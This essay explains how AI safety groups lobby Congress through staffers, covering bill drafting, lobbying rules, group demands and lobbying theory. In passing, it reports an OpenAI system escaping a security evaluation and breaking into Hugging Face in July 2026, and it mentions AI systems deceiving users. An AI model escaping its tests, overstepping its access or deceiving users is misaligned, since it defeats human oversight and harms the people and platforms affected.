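# How AI safety advocates try to influence the US Congress through its staff, and whether it works

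## How congressional offices work and how a bill gets written

AI safety advocates, who worry about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, try to persuade the US Congress to regulate the companies that build it. Since 2023 several groups have done this through direct advocacy, which means making a case to legislators or their staff in person or in writing, rather than working through the press, research or elections. Congress has 535 voting members, 435 in the House of Representatives and 100 in the Senate, and the two chambers employ about 15,000 people. Most of the advocates' meetings are with these employees. A meeting's possible effect depends on what the aide has the power to decide, and at what stage of the lawmaking process. Advocates may be heard, which political scientists call access, without changing what the office does. An office may also act on their advice without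 any effect on the law.

### The personal office

Every member has a personal office, with staff in Washington and in the home state or district. House rules allow each representative up to 18 full-time employees and four part-time or temporary ones. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) counted about 15 people per office, just over eight of them in Washington. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) counted 4,162 people in senators' offices, or about 42 per senator, 25 of them in Washington. Both counts come from telephone directories, because neither chamber appears to publish an official tally.

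Members arrange their offices as they like, but the jobs follow a fairly standard hierarchy. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research arm, used 1,377 job advertisements to identify typical duties in *Congressional Staff* (2025). The pay figures in the table, in 2026 dollars, come from CRS's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026).

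| Role | Main work | Median House pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff | Runs the office, manages senior staff, advises the member on priorities and politics | $190,046 |
| Legislative director | Leads the policy team and briefs the member on all policy matters | $122,657 |
| Legislative assistant | Covers between one and nine issues, drafts bills and amendments, writes memos, meets advocacy groups | $80,110 |
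| Legislative correspondent | Answers constituents' mail, tracks legislation, supports the policy team | $62,921 |
| Staff assistant | Answers the telephone, greets visitors, helps with tours and interns | $61,643 |

House staff salaries must fall between $45,000 and $228,000. The median salaries probably overstate pay for junior jobs, since the sample includes only people who held one title in one office for a whole calendar year.

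The member decides how to vote, which bills to introduce and which to cosponsor (formally sign on to as a supporter), usually on the recommendation of staff. The Senate Employment Office's guide for job seekers lists advising on votes and cosponsorship among the duties of policy aides, and reviewing their work among those of the legislative director. A legislative assistant can therefore stop a proposal by not passing it up, but can rarely commit the office alone. The chief of staff tends to get involved when a decision carries political risk. An AI group usually meets first with the legislative assistant who covers technology. That assistant may also cover several unrelated subjects, and the advertisement for the job probably asked for no more than two years' experience in Congress. Some offices also have a fellow, a specialist who works there for a limited period and is often paid by an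 outside organisation.

Aides also leave quickly. LegiStorm (2026), a company that sells data on Congress, put its turnover index for 2025 at 0.72 for the average House office and 0.29 for the Senate. The index compares the annual salaries of people who left with the salaries the office actually paid. LegiStorm cautions that the index runs high until the year's last pay records are out, and the 2025 figures date from mid-January 2026. They also include many Republican aides who left for the new Trump administration. But House turnover was already a concern. Hetrick (2023) reported in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst* that it was 55% higher in 2021 than in 2020. The House responded with 21% more money for personal offices and the $45,000 pay floor. A House aide whom advocates have briefed well may still leave before the bill advances.

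### Committee staff and leadership staff

Congress does most of its serious legislative work in committees. Each covers a set of subjects and has its own staff. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, hires the majority staff. The ranking member, the senior member from the other party, hires the minority staff. In the Senate, the minority is entitled to at least a third of the money for committee staff, according to the U.S. Senate's history of its committees.

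Petersen counted 1,170 committee staff in the House in 2023, 38% fewer than in 1977, and the Senate had 1,194 in 2022. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology law alongside health care and energy, had 88 staff. Its Senate counterpart, the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, had 71. Committee aides are generally more specialised and better paid than aides in personal offices. The Congressional Research Service reports median pay in 2025 of $129,509 for a professional staff member on a House committee and $197,611 for a chief counsel, though the second figure is based on only five people.

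Committee chairs and their counsels matter most to anyone who wants a law passed. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the meeting where the committee amends a bill and votes on it. The counsels usually prepare the text for that meeting. A group could recruit thirty cosponsors and still fail if the chair's counsel thinks the bill is unworkable or the chair has a rival bill.

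The party leaders sit above the committees: the Speaker of the House, the majority and minority leaders, and the whips who count votes. Fewer than 200 people work for them in each chamber. Leadership aides decide what reaches the floor and take over the negotiation of large packages, which leaves less for ordinary members to do. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021) traced the consequences in House payroll records from 1993 to 2014. The median office spent 27.1% of its allowance on policy staff in the mid-1990s but only 18.3% at the end of the period, while constituent service and communications held up better. The decline was similar in both parties and continued when control of the House changed hands, so Crosson and colleagues attributed it to leaders centralising the work and members concentrating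 on re-election, rather than to conservatives trying to shrink government by shrinking Congress.

Their data stop more than a decade ago. More recently, Awan estimated in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that policy staff make up about 21% of the workforce in House members' offices, and interns and other temporary staff about 19%. The 21% is a share of people, which is not comparable with a share of money, so it does not show a recovery. Permanent posts for staff assistants, legislative correspondents and legislative aides fell by about 16% between 2016 and 2025, and more than 5,750 interns worked there in 2025.

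### An imagined AI bill

Suppose a representative wants a law requiring companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

Members of Congress often want to act on an issue before they know what they want to do. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described the usual request from staff as "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. The legislative assistant then has to find out what the options are, often within days, and this is an outsider's best chance to influence the bill. An advocacy group can save the assistant a good deal of work by bringing a one-page summary, a few paragraphs of possible text and the name of an engineer who will take a call, but companies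 and trade associations bring the same things.

To have the bill drafted, the aide next sends a request to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan body of lawyers who turn policy into statutory language (the Senate has its own). The lawyer must first understand the problem and the intended solution, according to the office's *Career Opportunities*. For the imagined bill, the lawyer needs to know what counts as an incident, which companies must report one, whether that depends on computing power, revenue or what the model can do, and what happens to a company that doesn't report one. The aide may well call an outside expert for the answers, but the expert cannot call the lawyer, because the office does not serve the public and keeps its dealings with members confidential.

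An outside group's own wording can still end up in a bill. Some members bring finished text and ask the office only to format it, without legal review. Ballou (2020), who then ran the office, told a House subcommittee that these requests were a significant part of its work, but he did not say who had written the text.

The drafters prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), according to testimony by Burke (2025), Ballou's successor. Members introduced only 10,564 bills in the House during that Congress. Requests in the first 60 days of the next Congress were up 72% on the same period two years earlier. The office had 78 attorneys, 58% of them with less than ten years' service. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that bills congressional offices draft with AI have added to the load. The lawyers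 give priority to bills close to a markup or a floor vote, so a first draft from a junior member may wait.

Once the bill is drafted, the aide looks for cosponsors. The office sends other offices a "Dear Colleague" letter, and their legislative assistants and directors decide whether to recommend cosponsoring. Advocates are useful because they can visit dozens of those offices, while the bill's author has only one or two aides to spare. An early cosponsor from the other party helps most. But members give up little by cosponsoring and don't commit to vote for the final text, so a long list of cosponsors is weak evidence that a bill will pass.

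The member then introduces the bill, and the Speaker, on the advice of the House parliamentarian, refers it to one or more committees according to its subject. Outsiders have no part in the referral, but the way a bill is drafted can affect which committees receive it. A bill that requires reports to the Commerce Department tends to go to Energy and Commerce. If it also asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test models, the Science Committee will probably claim jurisdiction too, and the member then has to satisfy two chairs.

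Most bills go no further. If the chair takes an interest, the committee may hold a hearing. Staff pick the witnesses, write a briefing memo and draft the members' questions. An advocacy group can propose a witness, supply one, or send questions to a friendly aide. Before the markup, the committee's counsels negotiate with the minority and often replace the entire text. Personal-office aides prepare amendments for their own members. By this stage, an outsider who objects to a definition needs to have replacement wording ready and to reach the counsel who holds the draft, because a general statement of concern comes too late to be of much use.

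A bill that clears the committee still needs time on the floor, which the leadership controls. The House can pass uncontroversial bills under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, a single senator can block quick passage, and a contested bill generally needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the president. By this stage, an advocate's useful contacts are leadership aides and the staff of undecided members, and calls from those members' constituents may count for more than policy papers.

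Members also attach measures to must-pass bills, which Congress passes every year, chiefly the defence authorization and the bills that fund the government. The imagined reporting duty could go into the defence bill as a floor amendment, or late in the year when committee leaders from both chambers settle the final text in private. That bill runs to more than a thousand pages, so a short AI provision may attract little attention. The negotiators must still agree to it, and they will normally ask the chair of the committee responsible for the subject. An outsider using this route depends almost entirely on a few committee and leadership aides.

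A bill is unlikely to become law by any route. The 118th Congress enacted 274 public laws, so even if every one had begun as a House bill, fewer than 3% of House bills would have succeeded. That count leaves out bills whose text became law as part of a larger bill, which often happens with technology measures.

### Scrutiny without a bill

Congress can also press companies and agencies without passing legislation, and a single office has more freedom to do this. Any member may write to an AI company and ask how it tests its models. The letter doesn't need a vote or a chair's approval, and a legislative assistant can draft it in an afternoon. But it has no legal force, so the company can answer vaguely or not at all.

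Hearings are more useful to advocates because the witness has to respond in public and members can send written questions afterwards. LegiStorm counted 904 House and 897 Senate hearings in 2025, and staff had to prepare questions for each. Advocates can supply those questions, along with documents or the names of former employees willing to talk. For a full investigation, only a committee can subpoena documents or testimony, and the majority controls that power, so the decision is again up to the chair.

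### Where staff get their expertise

Congress has its own agencies that answer staff questions. The Congressional Research Service writes reports and confidential memos for members and committees. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and reports on whether they work. Neither recommends that a member vote for a particular AI bill.

From 1972 Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995, when it cost $22 million a year, and cut House committee staff by about a third around the same time. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team to take on part of the closed office's work,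 and it has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that this was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. According to the same article, lobbyists, companies and outside groups now fill the gap. Those groups include think tanks such as Kosar's. A legislative assistant with a question about AI will therefore often get the quickest answer from someone with an interest in the outcome.

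### Lobbying and tax law

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines who has to register. A person counts as a lobbyist if an employer or client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time for that employer or client over three months. Testimony at a hearing does not count as a lobbying contact. Preparation and research for lobbying contacts count towards the 20%. An organisation with such a person on staff must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm must register once a client pays it more than $3,500. Registrants report every quarter on the issues and bills they worked on, the money involved and the chambers or agencies they contacted, but they do not have to name the offices they visited. Volunteers and ordinary constituents do not have to register.

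Tax law separately limits lobbying by 501(c)(3) charities, which include most think tanks. Donors can deduct their gifts to these groups, but the groups must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do. Because that phrase is vague, most charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a fixed scale instead: 20% of the first $500,000 of annual spending on their charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year for lobbying. A charity that spends $3 million a year on those purposes can therefore spend $300,000 on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators. Under this option, direct lobbying means giving a legislator or aide a view on specific legislation, including a specific proposal that nobody has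 yet introduced, so a general briefing on how AI models fail does not count toward the limit.

A 501(c)(4) advocacy group can lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Advocates for many causes therefore run two organisations, a charity for research and education and an advocacy group for asking members of Congress to support a bill. The two can share staff if they keep separate accounts.

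## Why AI safety advocates take their case to Congress

### The groups and what they ask for

At least seven groups pressed Congress over catastrophic AI risk in 2026.

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a research charity, the Center for AI Safety. The CAIS Action Fund appeals to national security and American leadership, and has joined a coalition, led by a Republican and a Democratic senator, that wants more investment in AI for science.
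- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a former member of Congress, Brad Carson, as its president. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* is a long list, running from whistleblower protection and tests for dangerous capabilities to export controls on chips and faster permits for data centres.
- Encode AI began as a student movement and works on children's safety as well as catastrophic risk. In a joint letter, Common Sense Media and others, Encode among them, welcomed federal protection for families as long as the states kept their authority to protect residents.
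- The Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to set federal rules, as Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argued on its behalf. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, supports independent audits, which an industry group told the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* could expose trade secrets.
- The Future of Life Institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it.
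- ControlAI, which started in Britain, wants a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- PauseAI US organises volunteers around the country. It wants an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful general models until someone can show that they are safe.

In September 2026, ARI, the Alliance, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter to the Senate's leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits of advanced models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. A month earlier, Rocco had announced a similar plan in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, which would also let the government see which models companies use only internally and how far they have automated their own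 research. ARI and the Alliance have both opposed preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. ArcaMax reported that they objected to it in a bipartisan House draft in June 2026, although the Alliance liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk.

Under an audit system, a company may keep building more capable models as long as each one passes. ControlAI and PauseAI US want a limit that no company may cross. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to set such a limit. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and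 rules in place. The bill "faces long odds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A group can support both audits and a pause, as the Future of Life Institute does. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied for mandatory audits, thought that audits would make a later pause easier. His model bill required private audits and let a government office block a release. It also made wholesalers of AI chips tell the government about large sales, and made the largest data centres meet security standards and check who their customers were. Green-Lowe wanted the government to know who was gathering chips so that it could order a pause if it ever decided to. ControlAI is stricter, and turns down measures that leave the risk of extinction in place, such as moratoriums on data centres. Someone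 who thinks no audit could detect a dangerous superintelligence has reason to go further and oppose audits, because passing one would give the next model official approval.

### Laws that last

In May 2025 Green-Lowe published a fundraising appeal that explains why his group chose Congress. Competition pushes AI companies to release models early, he argued, and a voluntary standard fails if one company ignores it. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and, by his account, broke the promise at no financial cost. So someone has to compel the companies. A president can do so by executive order, but the next president can cancel it, as happened to Joe Biden's October 2023 order. A state can pass a law, but Congress can override it, or federal politicians can press the governor to veto it, as members of California's delegation did before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed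 an AI safety bill. Congress, by contrast, very rarely repeals a law.

That same month, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Marcus and state legislators objected that the ban would block existing laws on election deepfakes and put nothing in their place. The Senate later removed it. The episode supports Green-Lowe's claim that state laws are vulnerable. Protecting those laws also gives advocates a reason to be in Washington, even if they expect no new federal law.

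But Congress passes very little. In February 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. States move faster. Newsom signed two AI bills in September 2026, one of which sets up a register of AI auditors, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Even if a state law lasts only three years, it does more good than a federal bill that never passes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories trying out different approaches, so work in a state capital may also produce text that Congress can copy.

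The executive branch can act quickly too, though perhaps not well. The Institute for Law & AI criticised one federal intervention against an AI company as heavy-handed and hastily assembled from powers not designed for frontier AI. It concluded that Congress should legislate. Advocates can also press the companies directly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* points out that employees, investors and customers all have some influence over them. In the comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe accepted that lawsuits, boycotts, changes to corporate charters and voluntary technical standards are worth pursuing.

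He answered concerns about the slowness of Congress by saying he had never expected a law in any particular year. He wanted staff to know his proposals and take them seriously by the time Congress decided to act, and he thought even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe was worth the money. The same reasoning would justify paying for work in Sacramento or inside the companies. To show that Congress was the better choice, he would have needed to estimate how much each route changes the odds, and he did not offer an estimate.

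The elections of November 2026 somewhat improved the prospects for AI legislation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the next Congress. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Overriding a veto from President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he considers out of reach at current levels of concern. He suggests working around the veto with measures popular in both parties, must-pass bills, the confirmation of officials, and hearings. He does not think these would be enough, and wants California to act as a stopgap.

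### What congressional offices do not know

Advocates also argue that a short meeting is very useful because congressional offices know so little about AI. Green-Lowe described many staffers who had never heard that AI could endanger the public on a large scale. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, quotes more of Green-Lowe's examples. In December 2024, at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In early 2025, Green-Lowe met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model reaches its answers, and a district office director who wanted materials explaining what a data centre is. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, was struck by similar gaps in their knowledge. Many were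 surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

These are anecdotes from people whose organisations depend on donors believing them. They are still plausible, because each legislative assistant covers many subjects and aides don't stay long.

Green-Lowe's own account gives some reason to doubt that an office will act differently once it knows more. Congress produced two reports on AI in 2023 and 2024, and he says that a few members and many staff worked hard to have catastrophic risk fully considered in them. The finished reports contained no draft legislation on catastrophic risk and mentioned existential risk only in footnotes that dismissed it. Those staff already knew the arguments and still lost, presumably to colleagues or leaders who disagreed or had other priorities.

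In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that the leading companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Within days dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted there, said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. If so, one viral message reached most politicians after several years of briefings had failed to. An advocate could reply that the message worked so fast because aides already had some background, but nobody has the evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

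Some members now ask for this kind of help. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that twenty-six representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus in November 2026 and plan to bring in outside experts. Advocates will find it easier to get a hearing there, but so will the companies, because the caucus also intends to hear from AI developers.

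### Preparing for a crisis

Green-Lowe expected Congress to pass strong AI rules only after years of public organising or after a shock, and he thought a shock was more likely. He cited the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, the Dodd-Frank banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, and the pandemic relief payments. He argued that at such moments legislators turn to people they already know who have a plan ready. He believed the safety movement had already missed one chance in spring 2023, when warnings from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alarmed Congress but advocates had no bill and no network of contacts.

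Events in July 2026 provided a partial test. An OpenAI system escaped a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. That same day Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models, and two days later a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced another, requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The sponsors can hardly have written these bills from scratch in that time, so having ideas and text ready probably did help. It is unclear from the dates whether advocates had supplied any of that material.

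Then the pace slowed. In September ten representatives from both parties described the incidents as "warning shots" and asked House leaders to take up AI legislation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* noted that the House was about to leave until after the elections, a day ahead of schedule. By early December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Green-Lowe's precedents are all cases in which Congress acted, so they cannot show how often it fails to act after a shock. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) similarly contrasts the quick response to the financial crisis and the pandemic with a long reluctance to regulate technology companies.

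Advocates also lose relationships as aides leave, and the advocates themselves may leave. When Green-Lowe wrote his appeal, his organisation had about a month's money left and some of his staff were already looking for other jobs. Party leaders negotiate the large packages of bills, so a friendly legislative assistant in a personal office may have no part in writing an emergency bill.

Draft legislation stays useful longer. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, still listed the Center for AI Policy's model bill among the ambitious texts available for a large enough crisis, along with proposals from ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wiblin also urges people to draft laws now, while they have time to get them right. He expects that after a severe incident, many legislators who know little about AI will join the debate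 and the public will want a simple message, probably "ban superintelligence". If he is right, ControlAI has already prepared the slogan, and the groups that want audits will need to explain why their more complicated proposal would work better.

### Research or advocacy

Most people who work on AI policy for safety reasons do research. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe estimates that there are three researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio should be reversed. In 2025 he used the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations to sort people by job title, and counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. The ratio was still almost three to one after allowing for researchers who do some advocacy on the side.

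He argued for changing the ratio because research helps only if somebody uses it. A study that makes each advocate slightly more persuasive helps a movement with thousands of advocates a great deal, but helps one with fifty very little. He also thought researchers had already established the main point, that developers have too little incentive to be careful, and that the remaining task was to overcome political resistance. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that does advocacy itself, repeats the figure of 3.6 and concludes that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research.

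The figure is Green-Lowe's own count, and he did not publish the list behind it. He left out his own staff of ten, because he expected them to lose their jobs, and researchers based in Britain. These omissions skew the ratio in opposite directions. A more careful count would still show only the relative size of the two groups, and a donor needs to know what one more person in either would achieve. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money but puts no particular weight on the ratio.

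Several large funders evidently disagreed with Green-Lowe in 2025. He says some told him that politics no longer looked like an effective way to promote AI safety, and others said they had more promising uses for the money. None gave him a specific criticism of his work. In reply to his appeal, someone who worked in government relations suggested that press coverage linking safety groups to their wealthy donors may have frightened funders away.

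Another worry is that advocates are asking for laws before they know which ones would help. For example, some lawmakers want the government to license independent organisations to audit AI companies. ethanelasky heard of draft conditions that would require auditors to be for-profit and bar them from hiring people who had recently left an AI company or taking money from funders linked to one. Such rules might exclude METR, a nonprofit that already evaluates frontier models. An advocate who supported "independent audits" in general could therefore help pass a law that shuts out some of the best auditors.

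Green-Lowe replied that an imperfect law protects people in the meantime, and that nobody needs more research to see that a company should get a second opinion before it releases a billion-dollar model. That is reasonable for a rule Congress can easily correct, but he chose Congress because its laws last, so mistakes in them would too. To deal with this, his model bill created an office to revise the technical thresholds as AI changed, but that would not help if Congress had chosen the wrong auditors.

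The two kinds of work overlap more than one would guess from the ratio. García Martínez found that lawmakers' questions often needed months of thought. A researcher with a finding about audits also still has to get it to the committee counsel who is writing the definition. The case for advocacy is strongest for findings that already bear on a particular bill, and weakest for subjects where advocates have not decided what to ask for.

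### Common knowledge and polarisation

ControlAI's plan depends on lawmakers influencing each other. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, describes its method, the Direct Institutional Plan, as systematically and repeatedly meeting everyone relevant in the democratic process, explaining the danger, and asking them to act. The group intends this awareness to lead to a coalition of lawmakers, then national bans, and finally an international agreement modelled on those that limit nuclear weapons.

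ControlAI wants to create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A lawmaker who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. That fear fades once enough colleagues have spoken, and the next supporter is easier to win. A private briefing alone cannot create common knowledge, because nobody else learns of it, so ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a public statement.

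García Martínez reports that the first ten supporters in Britain were the hardest to get. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up, and the total had passed 100 by February 2026. Staff and members had warned the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

The growth fits the theory, but it would also fit other explanations. García Martínez mentions that deepfakes had made the harms of AI more visible and that AI was advancing quickly in everyday life. It is also harder to turn support into law in Congress than in Parliament. A hundred British parliamentarians can sign a statement without involving a committee chair, but an American bill with a hundred cosponsors still needs a chair to schedule it. In Britain, 126 of the 140 introductory briefings were with parliamentarians themselves,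 who can commit on the spot, while an aide in Washington has to persuade someone else first.

Opinion can also spread against AI safety. If it comes to look like one party's cause, members of the other party will have a reason to reject it whatever their staff have learned. To avoid this, Green-Lowe recommended seeking cosponsors from both parties and hiring staff from both, and he thought about four hours of training would rid most people of partisan habits. He conceded that a rude or ignorant advocate could do more harm than good. He answered the complaint that campaigning provokes opponents by saying that companies would fight a serious bill whenever it appeared. That is probably true of the companies, which already employ lobbyists, but it is less clear that voters and politicians who have not yet taken a side would oppose a bill regardless of the campaigning.

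By late 2026 Congress had not divided neatly by party over AI. The Korea Times reported that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and that the House Speaker largely deferred to the White House. Yet Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy were pursuing their own investigations and shutdown rules. In November ethanelasky still considered the AI bills less polarised than most issues and their final wording open to influence. Advocates can take little credit for this, since that summer's incidents gave both parties their own reasons to worry, but advocates do not seem to have alienated Republicans in Congress.

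## What theories of lobbying predict

ControlAI tries to brief as many lawmakers as it can, whatever their views. Whether that is a good use of a small budget depends on how lobbying works, which political scientists disagree about. Their four main explanations are that lobbyists trade campaign money or votes for policy, that they change legislators' minds, that they do work for legislators who already agree with them, and that they get a hearing that others cannot get. Under each explanation, advocates would visit different offices and look for different signs of success.

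### Exchange

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) treats trade policy as an auction. Each industry tells politicians how much it will contribute to their campaigns under each possible tariff. The politicians then choose the tariffs that maximise *C* + *aW*, where *C* is total contributions, *W* is the public's welfare, and *a* is the weight they put on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If nobody else is bidding, a group must offer at least *a* times what its policy costs the public.

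Goldberg and Maggi, in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, found that American trade protection in 1983 fitted the basic pattern, but they estimated *a* at between 50 and 88. Even at the lower figure, an industry would have to contribute $50 million for a policy that cost the public $1 million. Actual contributions are far smaller. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) put the median gift from a political action committee, which is how groups usually give campaign money, at well under $1,000. They also cite an analysis by Thomas Stratmann in which farm groups appeared to win votes on the 1985 and 1990 farm bills by raising their contributions by only $180 and $130. Stratmann's results therefore imply a far lower price for influence than Goldberg and Maggi's estimates do.

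The exchange theory has other problems. No court will enforce a deal to sell a vote, so either side can back out. Most campaign money comes from individuals, and *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder 2002) argues that people give mainly as a way of taking part in politics. Serlin and You (2026), who study trade lobbying, still consider the exchange theory at odds with much of the evidence.

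If the exchange theory of lobbying were right, an AI safety group with little money would have trouble getting meetings. It would do best to look for members who want something else it can supply, such as campaign volunteers or an endorsement, though its charitable arm could offer neither. A mild opponent would change sides for a large enough reward, but an AI company could usually offer a larger one. Money would win votes and favourable provisions, and briefings would make little difference. Yet congressional offices regularly invite think tanks and public interest groups with no campaign money to testify, and Hall and Deardorff regard the theory's inability to explain this as one of its main failures.

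### Persuasion

Lobbyists also know things that legislators need to know, but they have a reason to exaggerate, and legislators know it. Potters and van Winden (1992), in *Lobbying and asymmetric information*, showed that a biased group can still inform a policymaker when their interests partly conflict, but only if sending the message costs the group something and the group has more to gain from lobbying when the facts support it. The policymaker then learns more from the group's decision to lobby despite the cost than from the wording of its message.

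*Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen 1993) models a politician who can check what a lobbyist claims. The politician leans towards leaving things as they are. The lobbyist knows whether voters want a change but favours it regardless. The lobbyist always lobbies when voters want the change and sometimes bluffs when they don't, though a bluff is wasted effort if the politician checks. Politicians wouldn't bother to check if lobbyists never bluffed, and lobbyists would always bluff if politicians never checked, so in equilibrium both happen some of the time.

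The same arithmetic works for an aide who is unsure whether a risk is serious. In this example, with invented numbers, the aide thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. An advocate with a known bias always gives a warning when the risk is serious, and also gives one a fraction *f* of the time when it is not. After a warning, the aide should believe that the risk is serious with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*f*).

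| False alarm rate, *f* | Aide's belief after a warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 0% | 100% |

An aide learns nothing from a warning that an advocate would give regardless of the evidence. This is true even if the advocate is sincere, and it is a problem for groups whose staff joined because they were already convinced that AI is dangerous. These groups can reduce the problem by saying publicly what would change their minds, or by telling a congressional office when a frightening story about AI is wrong.

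If acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a real danger, the aide should act once the danger seems at least 50% likely to be real. A lobbyist's claim can raise the aide's belief that far only if the lobbyist bluffs in at most 25% of the cases where the claim is false. In Rasmusen's model, this bluffing rate depends on how hard the claim is to check. If checking is a tenth as bad for the aide as making a mistake, the rate is about 3%, and an unchecked claim is 90% likely to be true. If checking is half as bad as a mistake, the rate rises to 25%. If checking is any harder than that, the aide has no reason to act on an unchecked claim.

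The model implies that advocates do better with claims an aide can verify in an afternoon. The Congressional Research Service can confirm the gap in whistleblower law, for example, but an aide has no comparable way to check whether a future system would escape human control. The model also implies that aides should check more often when the lobbyist has a lot to gain and lobbying takes little time or money, as when an advocate asks for half an hour to discuss human extinction.

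The messenger's interests also matter. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Randall Calvert's argument that biased advisers are especially informative when they recommend something unexpected. Suppose an AI company's lobbyist admits that a risk is serious 10% of the time when it is, and 1% of the time when it isn't. An admission raises the same aide's belief that the risk is serious from 20% to 71%, while a denial lowers it only to about 18.5%. A safety group might therefore do better to bring a company engineer to the meeting than to make the argument itself.

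Sending several safety groups to the same aide doesn't help much either. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) found that a decision maker never gains from consulting two experts biased in the same direction. Two experts with opposite biases are always better than one, although a panel of extremists is useless. So the aide should also hear from a company, as many aides will anyway.

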